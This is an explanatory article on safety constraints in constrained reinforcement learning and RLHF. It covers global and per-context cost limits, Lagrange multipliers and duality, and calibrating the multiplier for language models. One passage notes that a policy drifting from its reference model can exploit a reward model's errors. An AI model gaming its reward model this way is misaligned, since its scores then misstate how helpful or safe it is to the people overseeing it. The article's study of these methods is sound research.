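# Global and State-wise Safety Constraints, and Lagrange Multipliers That Depend on Context

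## What are safety constraints and Lagrange multipliers?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A safety constraint limits the harm the agent may cause while earning it. For example, a car should arrive quickly without hitting anything, and a chatbot should be helpful without giving dangerous advice. A Lagrange multiplier is a number that sets how much each unit of harm counts against the reward. The designer multiplies the harm by this number and subtracts the result from the reward. With the right multiplier, a problem with a limit becomes an ordinary problem of maximising one score. How many multipliers the designer needs, and whether they stay finite, depends on the exact form of the limit, including whether harm must stay low on average or in every situation.

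### A vehicle that must brake in time

In one test task, a vehicle heads for a stationary obstacle. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) used this task to show what goes wrong with limits on averages, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) still uses it as a test case. The state s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the distance to the obstacle and the speed. The action a is how hard to brake. A policy π is the rule, possibly a random one, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Every step brings a reward r, which is higher the more gently the vehicle brakes, and a cost c, say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. When the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, the set-up is a Markov decision process.

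Whether any policy can keep a vehicle safe depends on the vehicle's state. At a constant deceleration b, a vehicle moving at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Ma and colleagues cap braking at 5 m/s², so a vehicle needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. A vehicle doing 20 m/s with 30 metres left will crash under any policy, and Ma and colleagues call such a state infeasible. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) stress that a policy can satisfy its constraint now and still lead to a state from which no safe action remains.

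Each run of a task produces a sequence of rewards and a sequence of costs. Researchers usually total each sequence by multiplying the entry t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and adding the results. Near events then count for more than distant ones, and the total stays finite even if the run never ends. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 at every step forever adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Ma and colleagues used this calculation to convert a practical rule, that at most 10% of steps may be dangerous, into a limit of 10 on the discounted total cost.

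Write R(π) for the discounted total reward that policy π earns on average, over all starting states, actions and chance events, and C(π) for the corresponding total cost. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. This is still how people commonly measure safety. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. A policy can pass with some episodes that cost 60, provided enough others cost little.

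### A chatbot that answers a prompt

The same problem is simpler for a chatbot. The prompt x is the starting state, the response y is the action, and the run ends there, so discounting drops out. Alternatively, each action can be a single token, one of the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, and the state is then the prompt plus the text so far. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this token-level description.

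*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) formulates a widely used version of the chatbot problem. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and each set of rankings was used to train a separate model. The helpfulness model supplies the reward r(x, y). The other model supplies the cost c(x, y), which is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. A refusal to explain how to become a serial killer therefore gets a low cost but also a low reward, while a thorough answer gets a high reward and a high cost.

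Training of this kind usually also subtracts a penalty from the reward for departing from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Peng and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model may be inaccurate, and a policy that strays too far from the reference can end up exploiting the reward model's errors.

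Dai and colleagues wanted to limit every response, and first wrote the constraint as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for any prompt x and any possible response y. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average of c. Some later work has moved part of the way back toward the stricter constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF among the successors, which replaces the plain average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

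### Five kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) divides seven formulations of safety constraints into two families. One family restricts an expected value, and the other requires safety almost surely, meaning with probability one. The global, per-step and run-total constraints in the table come from this survey. The per-context constraint follows Ma and colleagues, and the single-response constraint is the one Dai and colleagues started from.

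C(π, s) is the expected discounted total cost of a run that starts in state s. For a chatbot, it is the average cost of the responses to one prompt. "Context" means the input the policy receives before it acts, whether that is a state or a prompt.

| Limit | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Global | C(π) ≤ d | Cost stays within d on average over all contexts |
| Per-context | C(π, s) ≤ d for every starting state or prompt s | Expected cost stays within d in each context separately |
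| Per-step | c(s, a) ≤ w in every state visited | No single step costs more than w |
| Almost-sure, one response | Pr[c(x, y) ≤ d] = 1 for every prompt x | No response costs more than d |
| Almost-sure, run total | Pr[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d] = 1 | No run costs more than d in total |

In some states, called infeasible, no policy can meet the per-context limit, so Ma and colleagues impose it only on starting states from which some policy can meet it.

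When d and the way of counting cost are the same, the almost-sure limit on the run total implies the per-context limit, which implies the global one. If every run has a total cost of at most d, the average cost from each starting state is also at most d, and so is the average over starting states. The same chain holds for a limit on a single response, which is the one-step case of a limit on a run. Ma and colleagues prove that the per-context limit implies the global one when every starting state is feasible, and Peng and colleagues point out that a model safe on every response is also safe on average.

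Meeting a looser constraint does not guarantee meeting a stricter one. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1. Half of all runs start close to the obstacle and crash 20% of the time, while the other half start far away and never crash. The average cost is 0.1, which meets a global limit of 0.1, but the nearby starts break the per-context limit. Now suppose instead that slippery roads cause a crash in 10% of runs from every start. Every start meets the per-context limit of 0.1, but one run in ten still has a cost of 1.

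The per-step limit has its own letter, w, because it is measured in cost per step rather than cost per run. A per-step limit of w implies an almost-sure limit of w/(1 − γ) on a run's discounted total. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the total can stay within it only if every cost is zero, so the cumulative and per-step limits are equivalent, as Yang and colleagues observe. Even the global limit then forces every cost to be zero with probability one. This does not hold for the chatbot of Dai and colleagues, because its costs can be negative, so a very harmless response can offset a harmful one.

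A stricter limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the best attainable reward either stays the same or falls. Wachi and colleagues report that in practice the almost-sure formulations usually reduce the reward somewhat.

### Two meanings of "state-wise"

The literature uses "state-wise constraints" for two kinds of limits that apply state by state. For Ma and colleagues, state-wise safety limits the expected future cost from each starting state, which is the per-context limit. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), uses the term for a hard limit on the immediate cost at every step, with no averaging over past or future steps. One of its examples is a robot holding a glass, which must not let go until the glass is on a stable surface.

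In the earlier example, the vehicle is doing 20 m/s with 30 metres to go. It has not hit anything yet, so its immediate cost is zero and this step is within the limit. Its expected future cost, without discounting, is 1 because the crash is certain. A reader who confuses a limit on immediate cost with a limit on expected future cost will misclassify this state.

Some papers also use both meanings. Zhao and colleagues define their problem by immediate costs, then describe a method whose formula restricts expected future cost. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a condition that must hold at every time step and later applies the multiplier to expected future cost, with a general limit d. These two conditions are not equivalent when the limit is above zero. They are equivalent when the limit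 is zero and costs are not negative, because expected future cost is then zero exactly when every later step is safe with probability one.

One of the seven formulations of Wachi and colleagues limits the expected cost at each time step. This could also be mistaken for a limit on the cost of each state. But the expectation averages over all the states the vehicle might be in at that step, so low-cost states can offset a dangerous one.

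### The multiplier as a price

Suppose the vehicle chooses a single speed v for a stretch of road where an obstacle may appear. The reward is 10v − v², which rises until v = 5 and then falls as the ride gets rough, and the expected harm is v. Without a limit on harm, the best speed is 5, which gives a reward of 25. Limiting expected harm to d = 3 lowers the best speed to 3 and the reward to 21.

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the score:

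L(v, λ) = 10v − v² − λ(v − 3).

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. For a given λ, the speed that maximises L is (10 − λ)/2, which equals 3 when λ = 4. Maximising reward minus four times harm, without imposing the limit, therefore gives the same speed that the limit required.

The multiplier of 4 is the rate at which the best reward increases as the limit on harm rises. Raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 increases the best reward from 21 to 21.39, a gain of 0.39 for 0.1 units of harm, or about 4 per unit. This rate holds only for small changes. Raising the limit by a whole unit, from 3 to 4, adds only 3 to the reward, because the multiplier falls as the limit rises. At d = 6 the multiplier is zero, because the vehicle does best at speed 5 anyway and allowing more harm would not increase its reward. This is an example of complementary slackness, the rule that a multiplier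 is positive at the optimum only where its limit is exactly reached.

For a policy in a CMDP, the Lagrangian has the same form, L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the chatbot's version as the average of r − λ(c − d). The term λd does not depend on the policy, so once λ is fixed, the agent only has to maximise the total of r − λc, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do. Wachi and colleagues see this convenience as one reason the global limit is popular. Combining reward and cost in this way works cleanly when they share a discount factor.

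For any λ, the maximum of L is at least as high as the best reward under the limit, because the λ term never lowers L for a choice that respects the limit. In the example, this maximum is 25 at λ = 0, 22 at λ = 2, 21 at λ = 4 and 22 at λ = 6. The lowest of these values, 21, equals the best reward under the limit, which is called strong duality. A standard result guarantees that a λ achieving this equality exists when the problem is convex (roughly, mixtures of allowed choices are also allowed and do no worse than the average of their parts) and meets Slater's condition, which requires that some choice satisfy the limit with room to spare.

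Strong duality can fail, for example if the vehicle has only two speeds, 1 and 5. Speed 5 breaks the limit, so the best allowed reward is 9, but the best multiplier, again 4, gives a value of 17. Choosing between the speeds by tossing a coin closes the gap, because the average harm is then 3 and the average reward is 17. This is one reason the theory allows random policies, though randomizing helps only if the limit applies to the average harm.

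The right value of the multiplier isn't known in advance, so training has to find it, usually by dual ascent. Zhang and colleagues give the standard update, λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d), where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls while cost is below it, but never drops below zero. If the example starts at λ = 0 with α = 1, the best speed is 5, which is 2 over the limit, so λ becomes 2. The speed then drops to 4 and λ rises to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, halving its distance to 4 each time. With α = 4, λ jumps from 0 to 8, the speed drops to 1, and λ returns to 0. This cycle repeats indefinitely, with the vehicle alternating between too fast, at 5, and too slow, at 1.

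Real training is messier because the policy improves only a little between updates and C(π) is estimated from samples. Dai and colleagues alternate between adjusting the language model and adjusting λ. According to Zhang and colleagues, the multiplier tends to lag behind changes in the policy, so penalties are too weak at first and then too strong. This all applies to a single global limit, which has one multiplier. A per-context limit on a vehicle whose speed and distance vary continuously is infinitely many limits, each in principle with its own multiplier.

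## Why does a limit on average cost act as one fixed weight?

Under a limit on its average cost, a vehicle trains on the score r − λc with the same λ in every state, even though it can be in thousands of different states. To see why, we can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, rather than by how it chooses actions. The CMDP then becomes a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The cost limit is one row of this programme.

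### The linear programme

For each state s and action a, let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. This table of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure. Total reward and total cost are then sums over all state-action pairs:

R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a).

Not every table describes a possible policy, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. Write μ(s) for the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The CMDP becomes: maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all ρ(s, a) ≥ 0, subject to

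Σₐ ρ(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d.

A solution gives a policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ over all actions in s. There is one flow row per state but only one cost row in total.

Each row gets its own multiplier. Let v(s) be the multiplier for the flow row of state s, and λ the one for the cost row. Adding the rows to the objective and collecting everything that multiplies the same ρ(s, a) gives

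Σ μ(s) v(s) + λd + Σ ρ(s, a) [r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)].

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a Lagrangian of this kind, with separate multipliers for the flow rows and the cost rows. If the square bracket were positive for some state and action, raising ρ(s, a) there would increase the sum without end. The dual problem therefore minimises Σ μ(s) v(s) + λd, subject to λ ≥ 0 and

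v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a.

For a fixed λ, this is the standard linear programme for an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc. The smallest feasible v(s) is the highest total of r − λc the agent can expect from s onward. It accounts for everything that differs between states, such as how close the obstacle is and what may happen next. The multiplier λ is the same in every state because it belongs to a single constraint that sums over all states.

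Behaviour can still vary with conditions when the weight λ is fixed. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier speed example drives half the time on clear roads and half the time in fog. The reward at speed v is 10v − v² in both conditions, but the expected harm is v on a clear road and 3v in fog, and average harm must not exceed 5. For a given λ, the best speeds are (10 − λ)/2 on clear roads and (10 − 3λ)/2 in fog. Average harm is then 10 − 2.5λ, which equals 5 when λ = 2. The vehicle therefore drives at 4 on clear roads and 2 in fog.

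At those speeds, one more small unit of harm would add about 2 units of reward on either road. If the rates differed, the vehicle could raise its average reward without raising average harm by going slower where extra harm adds little reward and faster where it adds more. A shared allowance for harm is therefore used best when extra harm adds reward at the same rate everywhere. The amount of harm still differs, at 4 on clear roads and 6 in fog, and the clear roads make up for the excess in fog.

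### Zero duality gap

The linear programme above has finitely many states and actions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that strong duality also holds when states and actions are continuous. This was not obvious, because total reward is not a concave function of the policy. For example, a policy that always steers left around an obstacle gets past it, and so does one that always steers right. A policy that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin at every step may steer left, then right, and hit the obstacle, so it does worse than either.

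Averaging the two occupancy measures avoids the problem. This is equivalent to tossing a coin at the start of the run to choose one of the two policies, then following it throughout. Some policy always produces the averaged occupancy measure, and its reward and cost are exactly the averages of the two originals. Let F(d) be the best reward attainable under the limit d. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, the resulting policy meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two rewards, so F at the average limit is at least that high. F is therefore concave, and by a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together imply strong duality.

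Besides Slater's condition, the theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that the policy can be any policy, including a randomized one. If there are several global limits, each has its own multiplier.

Real agents can choose only policies that their neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the dual value differs from the true optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). The constant grows with the size of the multipliers, and at γ = 0.99 dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. They also concede that many networks in use don't meet the matching assumption, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution.

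A small grid world illustrates both results. The short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished with an exact solution for each λ and shrank more slowly with a single learning step per update. It grew when the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid alike, and the policy with the largest blocks never learned a successful route.

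Equal values do not always identify the right policy. The two-speed vehicle from the previous section scores 17 at either speed when λ = 4, but only one mixture of the speeds reaches the limit exactly. This example qualifies the inference drawn in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that constrained learning should be no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the search for the multipliers.

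### λ as a slope

In the earlier speed example, λ was the rate at which the best reward F(d) rises with the limit d, and the same holds for any CMDP. At the optimal λ for a limit d, no policy scores more than F(d) on R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). A policy that keeps its cost within some other limit d′ therefore earns a reward of at most F(d) + λ(d′ − d). As a function of d′, this bound is a straight line of slope λ that touches F at d and never falls below it. Since F is concave, its slope never rises as the limit loosens.

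In the fog example, λ = 4 − 0.4d, so λ is 2 at a limit of d = 5 and reaches zero at d = 10, where the vehicle can drive at its preferred speed on both roads. If only two speeds are available, F is a straight line between limits of 1 and 5, and λ is 4 at every limit in between.

The value of λ also depends on how often each situation occurs. If only one stretch in ten is foggy, λ falls from 2 to about 1.1, and the vehicle's speed in fog rises from 2 to 3.3. So λ changes when the designer picks a different limit or collects different data, but not as the vehicle drives from one road to the next.

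### The language-model case

Dai and colleagues brought this machinery to language models with their limit on the average cost of responses. (They add their own d to the cost, so it has the opposite sign to the d used here.)

A limit on average cost needs a cost scale with a meaningful zero. Rankings show only which of two responses is more harmful, and adding the same number to both costs would leave the ranking unchanged. The crowdworkers therefore also labelled each response as harmful or harmless, and the cost model learns the zero point from these labels.

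Once the penalty for leaving the reference policy is included, the best policy for a given λ has an explicit formula. For one prompt x, the aim is to choose response probabilities π(y | x) that maximise

Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − λc(x, y)] − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

The probabilities for one prompt do not appear in the sum for any other, so with λ fixed every prompt is its own problem. The probabilities must add up to 1, which means that at the optimum the derivative with respect to each of them equals the same constant η:

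r(x, y) − λc(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β = η.

Solving for π(y | x) and choosing η so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x, λ),

where Z(x, λ) is the sum of the numerators over all responses to x.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses to a prompt equally often, and β is 1. One is a full answer with reward 2 and cost 1, and the other is a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. The new policy gives the answer 88% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 1, and 12% at λ = 2. Each increase of 1 in λ divides the odds of the answer by e², because the costs differ by 2. Since the same λ applies to every prompt, this would also happen for any other pair of responses with that cost difference.

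### Finding λ without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the formula to find λ while leaving the language model untouched. The method, called LARA, puts π_λ back into the Lagrangian. A choice among all possible policies then shrinks to the minimisation of a function of one number:

g(λ) = β · (average over prompts of log Z(x, λ)) + λd.

The slope of g is d minus the average cost of π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost among the responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. This is never negative, so the average cost never rises as λ increases. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, then λ = 0 is the solution. Otherwise, one can repeatedly halve an interval of λ values until the average cost equals the limit.

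The calibration set had 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled responses each. The LARA team repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of this set, which took about two minutes, and kept a value near the top of the resulting range to be cautious. Their theorem guarantees that the estimate approaches the true λ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, if g curves upward by at least a fixed amount. But one of the constants in the error bound grows exponentially as β shrinks, so for small β the bound guarantees little with only 20 responses per prompt.

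To use the result, a model can generate 20 responses to a new prompt and return the one with the highest r − λc (best-of-N sampling). For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, this gave the following values.

| Limit d on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
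| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Tightening the limit from −3.75 to −4.00 adds about 0.3 to λ, while tightening it from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten. Near the lowest average cost that the model's own samples allow, even a slight further reduction requires a very large penalty, and no multiplier can push the average below that point. The first rows also show some excess caution, because a limit of −3.50 was already barely met at λ = 0.

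Learned reward and cost models scored the responses to 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-N with the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, the fine-tuning method of Dai and colleagues, did better than both.

When GPT-4o-mini graded the same responses, changing λ made hardly any difference to the best-of-N results. Its grades for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. The LARA team concludes that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one, which would explain why λ had so little effect. Alternatively, changing λ may affect the scores of learned cost models more than it affects harm as other judges see it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

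LARA ties λ to the limit only for methods that score whole responses. Decoders that instead adjust the probability of each next token would have to sum over every possible continuation to follow π_λ exactly, which is not feasible. For these decoders, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the calibrated λ as a heuristic, with no guarantee that average cost stays within the limit. The learned models scored all the token-level decoders as less helpful than the model those decoders started from.

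The formula gives the right λ for an ideal policy, but a network trained to learn π_λ can respond differently to the same λ. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a λ computed once from the formula with a λ updated after each round of fine-tuning. The targets for a 7-billion-parameter model were improvements of between 3 and 9 points in average safety score. With the one-time λ, the model tended to fall short of the small targets and overshoot the large ones. Repeated updates brought it closer to all of them.

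### Finding λ during training

The usual alternative is to adjust λ while the policy learns. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjusted λ.

This is consistent with strong duality, which guarantees that some constant λ gives the optimal value, but that constant need not be in a list of seven. The best constant may lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

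Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in robotics simulations, reported in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark. In four, a robot must reach or move something while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a simulated body must run fast without breaking a speed limit. They trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotted reward against cost. Including the comparisons described below, they did 2,480 training runs.

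The plots are estimates of F, and their slopes show how much reward a stricter limit would take away. In a task where a robot circles inside a bounded area, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that. In a button-pressing task, the slope hardly changes. For a one-legged hopper, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The hopper's curve can't be the true F, because it gets steeper again as the limit loosens and F is concave. Imperfect training, noise or the smoothing of the curves must have caused the bend. The software also rescales the reward and cost gradients so that λ = 1 gives them equal weight, so the λ values in this study are not slopes.

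Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting λ, at two limits per task: a constant read off the earlier sweep, dual ascent, and a PID controller. A PID controller can respond to the present excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate at which cost is rising. They tested it only with the response to rising cost switched off.

Among methods whose mean cost stayed within the limit, dual ascent did best in seven of the 16 comparisons, the controller in six and the constant in two. In the remaining comparison, all three exceeded the limit. The best method often changed when only the limit changed. The constant's mean cost exceeded the limit in seven comparisons, the controller's in seven and dual ascent's in four.

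The constant was meant to be the optimal one, so its seven failures show how hard it is to read λ off noisy curves. On the circling task with a limit of 25, it instead kept the average cost far below the limit, at less than 5. Results varied widely between runs of the same method, so an average within the limit did not guarantee that any single trained policy was. The study raises the question of whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

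### Convergence guarantees

Two recent methods for language models have theorems about the search for λ. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO works because the formula for the optimal policy can be rearranged to show that the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt equals β times the difference in their values of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. The Z(x, λ) term cancels out.

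Du and colleagues train one model on helpfulness rankings and compute reward differences from it. They then train a second model on harmfulness rankings for the current λ, update λ and repeat. This method requires two trained models, while Safe RLHF requires three.

After K rounds, the shortfall in reward and the excess over the limit are both at most of order 1/√K, plus errors from estimating costs and from gaps in the preference data. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, not necessarily to the last one. It also covers an algorithm with restrictions on the search that, according to the paper, can be dropped in practice. Most of the tested models used a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. These models scored best on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but the final model of Dai and colleagues remained ahead on the Safe RLHF test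 prompts.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) addresses the convergence of the last policy, which is the one developers normally deploy. With ordinary updates, the policy and multiplier can circle the solution, so their averages converge but the policy and multiplier themselves do not. An optimistic update damps this circling by anticipating the next step, using twice the current gradient minus the previous one.

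If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the bound on how far the latest policy and λ are from the solution shrinks by a constant factor every round. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that they end up near the solution, at a distance that depends on approximation error. In a toy problem with two possible responses, ordinary updates kept oscillating while optimistic ones settled. The optimistic method also scored higher on both reward and safety with a 7-billion-parameter model, but Li and colleagues deliberately used step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the optimistic method is more robust to poor step sizes, but it doesn't show how the two compare when both are well tuned.

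## Is a policy chosen under an average limit still optimal in every state?

In an ordinary decision process, with no limit on cost, some policy is best from every state at once. An action affects only what happens from then on, so the best way for a vehicle to continue depends on its present position and speed and not on how it got there. This is Bellman's principle of optimality. In symbols, the highest total reward v(s) that the agent can expect from state s satisfies

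v(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)],

and a policy that always picks a maximising action is optimal wherever the run begins.

A policy chosen under a limit on average harm is not guaranteed to be optimal in every state, because the limit applies to all runs together. How much harm the agent may cause in one state therefore depends on how much harm occurs in other runs and how common those runs are.

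### One policy for each mix of starting states

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with two states, Left and Right, in an example adapted from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). In Left, the agent can stay, for a reward and cost of 0, or move to Right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In Right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 per step. The average total cost must not exceed 0.

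Take γ = 0 first, so that only the first step counts. Let q be the share of runs that start in Left, and m the probability that the policy moves when it is in Left. Then

R = qm + (1 − q) and C = qm − (1 − q).

Reward grows with m, so the best policy moves as often as the limit allows. That gives m = (1 − q)/q, or m = 1 if at most half of the runs start in Left.

| Share of runs starting in Left | Best probability of moving | Best average reward |
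|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1/9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Each run that starts in Right offsets the cost of one move in a run that starts in Left. When three in four runs start in Left, there is one offset for every three of them, so each can move a third of the time. If every run starts in Left, an agent that keeps this policy has an average cost of 1/3, which breaks the limit. If only half of the runs start in Left, the same policy moves less often than the limit allows and earns 0.67 instead of 1.

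The best policy still depends on how often runs start in Left when later steps count a little. With γ = 1/4, it moves half the time if 7/9 of the runs start in Left, and about 18% of the time if 90% do. Once γ reaches 1/2, the conflict disappears, because the later credits in Right make up for the cost of getting there.

The optimal policy can change with the share of runs that start in Left while the multiplier stays the same. With γ = 0, moving from Left scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0. Whenever more than half of the runs, but not all, start in Left, the optimal λ is 1, which makes the agent indifferent between the two actions. So λ is the same at 75% and at 90%, although the best policy moves three times as often at 75%. As with the two-speed vehicle, a standard algorithm that maximises r − λc may return a policy that always moves or always stays, and neither is optimal here.

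### A policy that stops being optimal on the way

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives a case in which the only optimal policy leads the agent to a state from which that policy is not optimal. Nothing about the problem changes in this case, whereas the trouble in the two-state example could be blamed on a change in where runs begin.

The example concerns averages over an endless run instead of discounted totals. Some states are bad, and the expected share of time spent in bad states must not exceed 0.125. A run starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it enters group 1, a set of states it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, the only place where the agent has a choice:

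| Action in y | Leads to | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Group 2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| b | Group 3 | 20 | 0.10 |

From x, action a gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which just meets the limit. Action b gives 0.15, so choosing it even occasionally would break the limit, and the agent must always choose a. But if a run started in y, b would give a share of only 0.10 and earn twice as much as a, so b would be optimal.

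The two problems also have different multipliers. For a run that starts in x, choosing b instead of a adds 5 to the average reward and 0.025 to the average cost, so λ must be at least 200 to keep the agent from choosing b. For a run that starts in y, both actions keep the average cost below the limit, so λ is zero.

### Should the limit change along the way?

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reply in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that the policy is still optimal in y, but for a problem with a different limit. Group 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected share, which leaves 0.025 for the runs that reach y. Since only half of the runs reach y, each may have a share of 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Under a limit of 0.05, only action a is allowed in y.

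More generally, a policy that is optimal from x must also be optimal from y under the limit that remains there. If another way of continuing from y met the remaining limit and earned more, the agent could follow its original policy until it reached y and then switch. Its average cost from x would still be within the original limit and its reward would be higher, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

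Chong and colleagues prove their own version from a set of optimality conditions that Haviv's example does not meet. One condition requires the score r − λc to have the same long-run average in every group where a run may end up. In Haviv's example, this means −0.2λ = 10 − 0.05λ, which holds only if λ is negative. The remaining limit of 0.05 is still correct, as the direct calculation shows.

*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with a fixed end date. The right multiplier depends on the starting state and the limit, and solving the problem again later usually changes it. A single policy can be optimal from every later state if the state includes the remaining limit.

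A limit that moves in this way can also become absurdly loose, as an example from Chong and colleagues shows. A person may win a lottery, and the expected share of time they spend broke must not exceed 0.3. Someone who doesn't win is broke 20% of the time, or 40% after buying a yacht. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 in 100 and the person never randomises. Even if a winner were always broke, the expected share would be only 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208. The remaining limit for a winner is 10.2, which rules out nothing because a share of time can't exceed 1. The optimal policy is to squander the prize, because winning is so rare that what happens afterwards barely affects the average.

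Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, object on principle to moving limits, arguing that a safety guarantee should not change with past outcomes. Once the agent is in y, it can no longer enter group 1, so the danger in group 1 should not affect its choice.

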